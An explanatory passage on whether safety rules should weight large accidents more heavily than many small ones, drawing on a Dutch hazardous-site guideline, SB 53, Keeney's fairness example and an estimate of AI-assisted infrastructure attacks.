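Some industrial safety rules treat one large accident as worse than several small ones with the same total number of deaths. Dutch planners long used a guideline for hazardous sites that allowed accidents with ten or more deaths up to once in 100,000 years, but accidents with a hundred or more only once in 10 million years. Ten times as many deaths therefore required a frequency a hundred times lower, whereas ten times lower would have been enough if deaths simply added. SB 53's definition similarly covers one incident with 51 deaths but not 51 incidents with one death each.

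Large accidents can fill hospitals, destroy whole communities and make people lose trust in their institutions. These are good reasons to fear them, and an assessor can estimate these further harms and add them to the total. If a chemical leak kills 100 people directly and 30 more because the hospitals are full, the death toll is 130. Also giving the accident extra weight for its size would count the hospital deaths twice.

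A stronger objection is that giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to more deaths. Under the Dutch guideline, a site where an accident killed ten people every 100,000 years was as acceptable as one where an accident killed a hundred every 10 million years. Accidents at the first site would kill ten times as many people on average. A death in a small accident is no less of a loss to the family than a death in a large one.

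Avoiding large accidents can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose planners must choose between letting one known person die and giving each of two people an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Many people would find the second option fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both, so planners averse to larger accidents would choose the first.

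A better reason for extra caution is that estimates for rare, severe events are the least reliable. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI-assisted attempts to disrupt critical infrastructure succeed 0.2% of the time, and that strategic attacks on a whole nation succeed 0.1% of the time. If both rates were ten times higher, the USD 67.9 billion total would rise by less than USD 0.1 billion, but AI would add one of these attacks about every 38 years instead of every 380.
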